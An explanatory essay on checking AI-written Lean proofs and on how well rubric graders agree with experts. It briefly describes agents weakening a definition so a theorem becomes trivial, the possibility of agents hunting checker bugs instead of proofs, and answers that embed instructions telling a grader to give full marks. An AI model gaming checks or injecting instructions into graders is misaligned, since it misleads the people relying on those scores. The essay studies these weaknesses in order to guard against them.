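People write machine-checked proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of an argument against the rules of logic. Anyone who runs the checker on the same file should get the same result, whereas developers who read the same patch often disagree about whether it is correct. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

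Until recently, writing machine-checked proofs was very slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. This proof has 13 million lines, far more than anyone will read, so people have to rely on the checker and concentrate on the parts it can't check.

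### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. The website of Lean has an example about prime numbers, shown here without its proof:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n

theorem exists_prime_factor :
    ∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ k, IsPrime k ∧ k ∣ n
```

The first line defines a prime as a whole number above 1 that is not divisible by any number strictly between 1 and itself. The theorem states that every n above 1 is divisible by some prime k.

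In Lean, a statement is a type, much like the types in the TypeScript example, and a proof is a value of that type, called a proof term. Here the term is a function that takes any number n, with evidence that n is above 1, and returns a number k, with evidence that k is prime and divides n. People and agents usually write short commands, and Lean builds the term from them. A comparatively small program called the kernel then checks that the term has the required type. As long as the kernel works, the result is reliable even if whoever wrote the commands was careless or dishonest.

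Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. An agent could add a false axiom or write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, but the command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, which exposes both.

The kernel can't tell whether a definition means what its name suggests. Suppose an agent shortens the first line:

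```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) := ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n
```

Now 1 counts as prime, because no number lies strictly between 1 and 1. Since 1 divides everything, the proof can return k = 1 every time. The theorem has become trivial, even though its text hasn't changed and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

A mistake in stating a theorem can also make it impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People tend to discover this kind of mistake when they fail to find a proof, but they get no such warning when a mistake makes the theorem easier to prove.

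### A bug in the kernel

The kernel that checks proofs can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing an odd number N with 3N + 1. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the "disproof" to a missing check on certain definitions. This allowed a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers pushed a fix an hour after somebody reported the bug.

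Kumar's file also passed nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer wrote in a different language. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) considers this a serious embarrassment for the idea of double-checking. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

But nanoda had failed because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed in a newer version. The false proof needed a flaw in each program to work. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code. A second checker is therefore much more useful if its author didn't copy code from the first. So far, the worry that agents will look for such bugs instead of proofs is mostly theoretical. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent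 try this unless somebody had asked it to.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was released as 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines.

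The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things.

| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | They used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
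| Does it prove that statement? | They put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem |
| Is the proof valid? | They ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, on the exported proof |

The statement is short enough to read. It takes two lines of Lean, which appear in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In ordinary notation, with ζ for the zeta function, they amount to

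$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

This means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not one of the long-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is one half. The statement also excludes s = 1, where the function has no natural value, because Lean requires every function to return a value everywhere.

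Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described this statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. They had also used the surrounding definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the definitions were faulty.

The separate file matters because a library of 17 million lines could contain its own altered definition of the zeta function, like the shortened `IsPrime`. A file that uses only Mathlib would not be affected by such a change. Exporting the proof similarly let the checkers read it as plain data, so any malicious code in the original files could not run.

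Compiling a proof this large is difficult in practice. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's writer to look at the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rechecking the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis was quicker. Sutherland reports that nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a new checker called con-leche took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

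*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks that Rubinstein ran himself at the University of Waterloo. He found that all the files compiled and that the five main theorems rest only on the three standard axioms. Those theorems include a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's run confirmed that the statements matched, and all six kernels he used accepted the proof. The long version had already settled the theorem, so the new one added little certainty, but it is easier for people to recheck and study. They still have to write much of the explanation. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein was drafting with AI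 help did not yet include a written-out proof of the central inequality.

### Statements that are hard to read

Most recent theorems have statements that are harder to inspect than the Riemann hypothesis. The company Axiom had its AI formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to a Xena post, the meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of which are not in Mathlib. The definitions include those of the sporadic groups, a few exceptions that fit no general pattern. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's AI proved it.

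The checked proof is good evidence that no definition leaves out a group. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a faulty definition had dropped one, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. A definition that was too broad and let in an extra group would make the theorem easier to prove, and the checker would still accept the proof, so only a reader can rule out that mistake.

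A quick look at the formal statement is sometimes enough to see that it differs from a paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results.

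Benchmarks for theorem-proving models have the same problem on a larger scale. Each task is a formal statement, often a translated exercise, and the model succeeds if the kernel accepts its proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five widely used benchmarks and their offshoots with automatic checkers, which produced 4,833 findings. They certified 398 mechanically, for instance by finding a counterexample to a supposed theorem or by showing that its assumptions could never all be true. The total doesn't give an error rate because it counts findings rather than broken tasks. They also found that defects can move scores in either direction. In the examples above, the trivial theorem about primes would raise a model's score, and the false version of Fermat would lower it.

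Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checking, cite a pipeline that turns a model's answers into Lean statements and tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. Since a false statement shouldn't have a proof, most of these errors probably arose in the translation into Lean.

### A written proof and its Lean version

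In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The company published a written paper and a Lean version. The Lean version establishes that the theorem is true, but not that every line of the written argument is correct.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, use a school-level example to show that Lean can accept an AI's formalisation of a proof even when the original proof is wrong. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The right factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT was supposed to put the user's argument into Lean, but it found the right factors and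 returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted.

In OpenAI's paper they found a subtler difference. Lemma 8.6 concerns a smooth function F of two variables and an operator N, which measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. N⁻¹ reverses N. The lemma limits the size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives, using the size of F and its derivatives. The written paper and the Lean code have, respectively,

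$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

where the norm with index m is the largest size that the function or any of its first m derivatives reaches. For m = 0 the paper needs four derivatives of F and the Lean code needs five. Leaving aside the constants, the Lean bound is weaker.

The reason is how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves with frequencies k. If F has r well-behaved derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as |k|⁻ʳ. Reversing N can add one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives adds m more, which gives |k| to the power m + 1 − r. In two dimensions, the sum is finite if this exponent is below −2. It is −3 for the paper's r = m + 4 and −4 for the Lean proof's r = m + 5, so this calculation supports both bounds. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs, but F has derivatives of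 every order, and the rest of the Lean proof works with the weaker bound.

So the mismatch doesn't affect the theorem. It matters to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, for a function with only four derivatives, because only the written argument supports the printed lemma. Bastounis and colleagues recommend ordinary peer review for written proofs even when a Lean version exists. They also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes. Like Rice's theorem, this limit applies to methods that must work in every case, and it doesn't show how often translations go wrong.

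*PaperFormalizer* (2026) involves a paper's author in translating it into Lean. An agent splits the paper into its definitions and results, and a second agent looks for errors and for statements with more than one possible meaning. If the text doesn't settle the meaning, the agent stops and asks the author. The author also decides on any repair that would substantially change a main result. Agents write the Lean version only after these steps, and they link each part to the sentence it formalises.

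The tool's makers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, five of the seven results did not hold as printed. A formula for the effect of a treatment in extreme events relied on an assumption the paper never made, and in the agent's counterexample the formula gave 3/2 when the true value was 3/4. In another paper, 15 of 29 results needed some revision. Three papers by the same group can't show how common such errors are, but they suggest that careful authors miss many of them. The weak point is the last step, in which agents compare each Lean statement with the English one. An author who can't read Lean still depends partly on a model's judgement that the two match.

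### Proofs about software

When engineers prove a theorem about a program, the theorem's statement is a specification, an exact description of what the program may do. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* names seL4 and work at Amazon Web Services (AWS) as examples of such proofs for real systems.

seL4 is the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can touch. In 2009 its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. This rules out crashes and whole classes of security holes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine-level code worked correctly. It also didn't cover how long operations take, so it couldn't exclude attacks that infer a secret from timing.

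AWS took a less laborious approach with Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding access always overrides one that permits it. These proofs cover only the model. The production code is a separate Rust program, which the engineers test by comparing it with the model on large numbers of random inputs.

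The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, which is why few companies have tried anything similar. Agents are reducing the work such proofs take. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the con-leche checker and a proof of its soundness under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a contradiction. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof". The checker is also efficient, executing about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on the whole of Mathlib.

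A compiler bug could still undermine con-leche, so Breitner had AI translate it into Rust and used another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two versions depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

This is an impressive result, but a checker is an unusually good subject for proof because its purpose is easy to state exactly. Breitner is also an expert who had already spent weeks on an earlier design before abandoning it as too slow. Success rates on ordinary programs are less certain. A 2025 benchmark called vericoding tested whether language models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language built for automatic proof, but on only 27% in Lean. Models have since become far better at proving theorems in Lean, so current models would probably score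 much higher. The rates also don't account for writing the specifications, which the benchmark supplied.

### The case for proof, and the cost of specifications

Hales values mathematics most for its reliability "in support of science and civilization", which formal proof protects. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) emphasises reuse. Once a lemma is in Lean's library, others can build on it indefinitely, and people who have never met can work on one proof without having to trust each other's care. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers, and gives instructions that require only a subscription to a leading model.

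Supporters of formalising mathematics disagree about how fast to do it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They expect that formalisation done poorly would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

When software proofs take little effort, the specification becomes the hard part, because people have to decide what they want in every case. For example, the faulty median function from the section on compilers returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 10. A reasonable person might specify the median as a number m such that at least half of the values are no larger than m and at least half are no smaller. The number 3 meets this specification, because three of the four values are no larger than 3 and two are no smaller. An agent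 could give a valid proof that the faulty function meets the specification for every nonempty list.

The specification excludes the fault only if it also requires the average of the two middle values when the list's length is even. Somebody who thinks of that case could instead write a test for it, but the test would cover only one list, while the proof covers every list. The specification also has to define the result for an empty list, which has no median, and a prover cannot determine whether the owner would prefer an error message or a zero.

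## Agreement studies: domain rubrics compared with expert judgement

Unlike a median, good medical advice cannot be specified exactly, so experts write a rubric for it. The resulting score can be wrong because the grader applies the criteria differently from the experts, or because the criteria leave out something that matters. Researchers use agreement studies to check for both problems.

### How a rubric becomes a score

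The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for a model to answer. *TheraAgent* (2026), which tests a treatment-planning agent on part of the dataset, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed over a year. They covered 26 specialties and 49 languages.

The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something that a good answer contains, and negative points penalise an error or a danger. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the answer follows instructions. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues explain in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), the grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, and the rest is arithmetic:

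$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has sprained his ankle and asks what to do. A physician might write four criteria for grading the answer. The last criterion describes an error, so marking it "met" means that the answer makes that error.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
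|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol for the pain | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Advises rest, ice and raising the foot | +5 | Met | Met |
| Explains when he would need an X-ray | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends ibuprofen or a similar drug | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | (10 + 5 − 8) / 20 = 0.35 | (5 + 5) / 20 = 0.5 |

Answer A recommends paracetamol, then ibuprofen if the pain continues. Ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin. Answer B is bland and never mentions painkillers.

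Ranking B above A seems right here, because the man can ask again about painkillers but may not learn about the danger until he bleeds. But the ranking depends on the size of the penalty, which another physician might have set differently. With a penalty of 4 points instead of 8, A would score 0.55 and overtake B. Even with the 8-point penalty, A would score 0.6 and overtake B if it explained when he needs an X-ray. X-ray advice doesn't make ibuprofen any safer, but when a rubric adds up points, good advice can make up for dangerous advice. The penalty also matters less in a longer rubric. Eight points take 0.4 off the score here, but would take off only 0.13 if the positive criteria were worth 60 points.

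A mandatory condition prevents this. If the rubric fails every answer that recommends ibuprofen, answer A scores zero whatever else it contains. FrontierCode's blocking criteria work this way. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional documents, goes further and ranks models by the share of answers that meet every criterion. It also reports the average share of criteria met, which gives partial credit.

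When conditions are mandatory, a single mistake by the grader can fail a good answer. If a grader judges 95% of criteria correctly and its mistakes are independent, a perfect answer passes a rubric of 20 mandatory criteria only 36% of the time. It therefore makes sense to reserve mandatory conditions for a few serious dangers that are easy to recognise, such as a forbidden drug.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The agents saw each paper but not its rubric, and the researchers then ran the agents' code on a fresh machine. One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The writers arranged each rubric as a tree, splitting each main result into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 requirements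 across the 20 papers.

Some requirements concern whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. The grader marks each of these as pass or fail, and every higher score in the tree is a weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper's main experiment has weight 3 and a supporting experiment has weight 1. Within the main experiment, correct code has weight 1, running it has weight 1 and matching the results has weight 2. An agent that writes and runs this code but gets different results earns 2/4, or 0.5, for the main experiment. If it never attempts the supporting one, its final score is

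$$\frac{3\times 0.5+1\times 0}{4}=0.375$$

This agent has reproduced none of the paper's findings. Starace and colleagues wanted partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved, but with partial credit, a score of 37.5% doesn't show that 37.5% of the findings were reproduced.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers have a grader and an expert mark the same criteria, then compare their verdicts to see whether the grader applies the criteria as an expert would.

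| | Expert: not met | Expert: met |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: not met | 24 | 8 |
| Grader: met | 6 | 62 |

They agree on 86 of the criteria. Precision is the share of the grader's objections that the expert shares, which is 24 out of 32, or 75%. Recall is the share of the expert's objections that the grader also makes, which is 24 out of 30, or 80%. F1 combines the two, and is low if either of them is low:

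$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.75\times 0.80}{0.75+0.80}=0.77$$

If we take the expert to be right, the grader wrongly accepted 6 of the 30 unmet criteria, so α is 20%. It wrongly rejected 8 of the 70 met criteria, so β is 11%.

Some agreement would occur by chance. The grader marks 32% of the criteria as not met and the expert 30%, so independent verdicts would agree on 0.32 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.70, or about 57%, of the criteria. Cohen's kappa is the actual improvement on chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

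$$\kappa=\frac{0.86-0.57}{1-0.57}=0.67$$

Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is. In the investment-banking study by Dücker and colleagues, the agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with the experts two-thirds of the time, but would have a kappa of zero and an F1 of zero for finding unmet criteria. F1, however, depends on the share of criteria that are unmet. A grader that always answered "not met" would have an F1 of 0.50 on the banking tasks but 0.75 on a set of personal-assistant tasks from the same study, because the agents failed a larger share of the criteria there.

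### How well graders apply the criteria

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests language-model judges on agents' work. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs one output with one criterion. The output is a research report in 1,615 cases and the full record of a coding agent's messages and actions in the other 843. Two groups of people labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81). The researchers then settled the differences.

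The study measures balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones, so guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged research reports best, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 judged coding records best, with 89.4%. The two human groups averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. The best models therefore applied these criteria about as accurately as people did.

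A judge that scores 89.4% can still raise many false alarms. The coding agents met 698 of the 843 criteria. If the judge is wrong about 10.6% of both the met and the unmet criteria, it correctly flags about 130 of the 145 unmet ones and wrongly flags about 74 of the 698 met ones, so more than a third of its flags are mistaken.

Peng and colleagues read the judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. Some judges accepted partial evidence as complete, and some added demands that the criterion did not contain. In one example, an agent had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys or mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but cited the rule as its reason. The criterion was that the agent had not quoted or paraphrased its hidden instructions. The judge marked it as met because the agent had kept the key secret.

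Coding records are probably harder to judge because they are about seven times as long as the reports and the evidence is scattered through them. Every tested model did worse on these records, often by more than ten points, when it had to judge four or five criteria at once. Changes to the prompt had mixed effects. An instruction to be strict raised one model's score on coding records by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2.

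The three best judges also made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records. On coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. A panel of different models might therefore correct mistakes that repeated votes by one model can't. Repeated votes did help, but nearly all the gain came from the first three to five.

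These scores apply to clear criteria. Peng and colleagues excluded two kinds of criteria that real rubrics contain. They removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and they also excluded those that depended on taste.

Banking work poses a different difficulty, because much of the evidence is inside spreadsheets and slides. Dücker and colleagues used BankerVerifierBench, their set of 2,464 labelled criteria, to compare four automated graders that each examine different evidence. The table shows each grader's results with Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model.

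| Grader | What it examines | Banking criteria misjudged | Personal-assistant criteria misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The record of the agent's actions, but not its files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the files that changed | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, in a fixed series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| Gandalf | The original files and the agent's tools, in steps that the model chooses | 9.2% | 5.3% |

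Gandalf, the researchers' own grader, had an F1 of 0.864 on the banking tasks, against 0.852 for Archipelago, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference was large when both used GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, with Gandalf at 0.892 and Archipelago at 0.765. Archipelago with GPT-5.4 rejected many criteria that the bankers had accepted, perhaps because this stricter model treated anything absent from the extracted text as missing from the file.

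The benefit of inspecting files therefore depends on the model. It also depends on the rest of the grader, since Agent-as-a-Judge could also open the files and still did worst on the banking tasks. Many criteria in the personal-assistant tasks concerned whether the agent had sent a message or created a calendar entry, which a record of its actions shows but text extracted from files often doesn't. Written guidance on banking conventions made Gandalf stricter without clearly raising its F1.

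Gandalf with Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall F1, at 0.895. With the older Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf misjudged 5% of the criteria about single figures, but 16% of those about visual style and 15% of those that required tracing a figure from one place to another. The error counts for this version give a kappa of about 0.79 against the final labels, slightly below the 0.82 between the two bankers. The comparison is loose because the final labels include later corrections.

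Graders with similar F1 scores can make opposite mistakes. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1 Sol in Gandalf lowered F1 only from 0.864 to 0.849. But the counts in the paper imply that α, the share of unmet criteria that the grader passed, fell from about 14% to 3%, while β, the share of met criteria that it failed, rose from about 7% to 16%. A bank that sends the work to clients would probably want GPT-6.1 Sol, the stricter grader, even though someone would have to recheck about one in six of the criteria that the work met.

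Starace and colleagues built an automated judge because people took tens of hours to grade a single replication. The judge, based on the early-2025 model o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.83 against human grades on partial replications of five papers and cost $66 per paper. A larger model reached 0.84 but cost more than ten times as much.

None of these studies tested outputs written to deceive the grader. An attacker can put instructions to the grader inside an answer, such as a request for full marks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites an experiment in which such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

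### How far experts agree with one another

Agreement with experts means less when the experts disagree among themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

| Study | Who judged | Agreement | Kappa |
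|---|---|---|---|
| Dücker and colleagues | Two bankers, on detailed criteria for files | 92.1% | 0.82 |
| Peng and colleagues | Two groups of trained annotators, on criteria chosen for clarity | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Physicians, on HealthBench answers | 77.5% | About 0.4 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Physicians, on health advice for Japan | 75.6% | 0.51 |

The HealthBench kappa is estimated from the overall figures. It is lower than the Japanese kappa, despite higher raw agreement, because 77% of HealthBench verdicts were "met", so raters would often agree by chance alone.

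Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Excluding the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns reduced disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points, so choosing graders more carefully would probably do little to reduce it.

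Clearer questions with more context might do more to reduce disagreement. The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians seem able to agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, but not on what a vague question required. Even so, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

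OpenAI's original grader for HealthBench, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This is more reassuring about the grader than about the physicians' labels, because when two physicians disagree, the grader has to contradict one of them, and the labels alone don't show whether it was wrong.

A grader can also do well on average while never taking a reasonable minority view. *SoK* describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners disagreed on a point the official rules left open. Of 26 language-model judges, 22 gave scores that fit or nearly fit the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible.

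### Rubric scores and overall preferences

Even if a grader applied every criterion perfectly, a rubric could rank worse work above better work. Its rankings can be checked against experts' overall preferences, since an expert choosing between two pieces of work can consider anything.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used preferences instead of rubric scores. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the output of AI models with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour.

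Two professionals agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with a professional 66% of the time. If one grader had a preference and the other called a tie, that counted as half an agreement, and picking winners at random would give about 50%. Professionals' preferences are therefore not a firm standard either, and they reflect appearance as well as substance. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best results and was particularly strong on layout and formatting, whereas GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. A rubric with most of its points for accuracy might have ranked GPT-5 first, and that would not obviously have been a mistake.

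In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys judged answers to 30 legal tasks both by scoring them against rubrics and by comparing them in pairs. The answers were written at three levels of quality (intermediate, good and excellent). According to *SoK*, the attorneys recovered the intended order almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs. Their rubric scores put the good answer above the intermediate one on 60% of the tasks, the excellent above the intermediate on 57%, and the excellent above the good on 53%. With only 30 tasks, the rubric results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

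Removing the rubrics' penalties raised these figures by six points at most, so badly chosen deductions weren't the main problem. When the two answers earned different points on a positive criterion, the better answer more often earned more. The criteria may have covered too few of the differences between the levels. The attorneys who used the rubrics also agreed only moderately with one another, which adds noise to the scores.

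This is the most direct evidence against rubrics, but it comes from 30 tasks in one profession. The intended quality levels are also not quite the same as usefulness to a client. If the better answers were also more polished, a side-by-side comparison would quickly reveal the difference, while a rubric about legal content might rightly leave out polish.

Pairwise comparison shows which of two answers is better, but not whether either is acceptable. Language-model judges that compare pairs also tend to favour answers because of their position or length. *SoK* objects that giving only a preference conflicts with an examiner's duty to give reasons. Graders can, however, combine pairwise comparison with a rubric. On US law exams, a judge that used the rubric to compare pairs of answers did as well as one that scored each answer separately.

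### Errors that no criterion mentions

In the warfarin example, an answer could recommend ten times the safe dose of paracetamol and still earn the 10 points, because the criterion doesn't mention the dose. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often rubrics miss such errors. They collected answers by the model o3 to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model make copies, each with one added error, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. They then graded the originals and the copies with HealthBench's rubrics.

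The most common result was a tie. If we count each tie as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the comparisons, so it scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. On HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark of clinicians' conversations, the rubrics did little better than chance. They had about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench.

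Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and judged in 80.3% of reviews that the added error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics favoured the original in most comparisons for only three of the 13 types of error. They were poor at catching wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood-pressure target, although the reviewers readily recognised these as harmful. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that a model might tell someone with chest pain to wait, but can't list every wrong number it might give.

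The experiment shows that a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer contains no dangerous error. It doesn't show how often models' own mistakes go undetected, because the researchers planted the errors. Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped, catching 90.6% of the invented studies and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But the researchers knew what to look for, and the grader also rejected many real studies, especially recent ones. Checking each claim against outside evidence caught many of the errors the rubrics missed, though it also raised objections to more than half of the original answers.

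A criterion that is correct in one country can also be wrong in another. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, where emergency numbers, available drugs and clinical guidelines differ. One original criterion penalised a false statement about the ingredients of a cough syrup. If the translators had replaced only the product's name, the criterion would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese product.

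Adapting the criteria reversed 17.7% of the grader's verdicts on the reworded criteria, whereas regrading alone reversed 7.3%. The ranking of 18 models changed much less, with about 91% of model pairs staying in the same order. Errors in individual criteria can largely cancel out in a ranking, so a stable ranking doesn't show that a rubric is safe for deciding whether one patient's answer is acceptable.

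### Rubrics written by models

Good rubrics take experts so long to write that many developers now have language models draft them. In the Japanese project, GPT-5.5 searched for local sources and proposed changes to each criterion, and specialists chose what to keep. They adopted the model's version for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Other physicians then reviewed the criteria without knowing who had written each one. They objected to 5.0% of the model's drafts that the specialists had adopted, and to 14.1% of the criteria for which the specialists had kept a plain translation.

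This is good evidence that a model can adapt a rubric, but physicians had already decided what HealthBench should reward and by how much, and the model was not allowed to change the points. Many of the reviewers' objections were about weights, duplicated criteria or criteria that combined several requirements, and addressing these requires considering the rubric as a whole.

In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) presents a system that writes the whole rubric with expert guidance. Three analysts compared its rubrics with expert-written ones without knowing the source, and each significantly preferred the system's. Some of the expert rubrics contained confirmed errors, so they are an imperfect standard. But the analysts chose the rubric they would rather grade with, and a convenient rubric can still reward the wrong things. The system's rubrics also ranked answers much as experts had. Those experts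 had graded with a rubric of their own, so this shows that the two rubrics agree but does not show that either matches an overall judgement.

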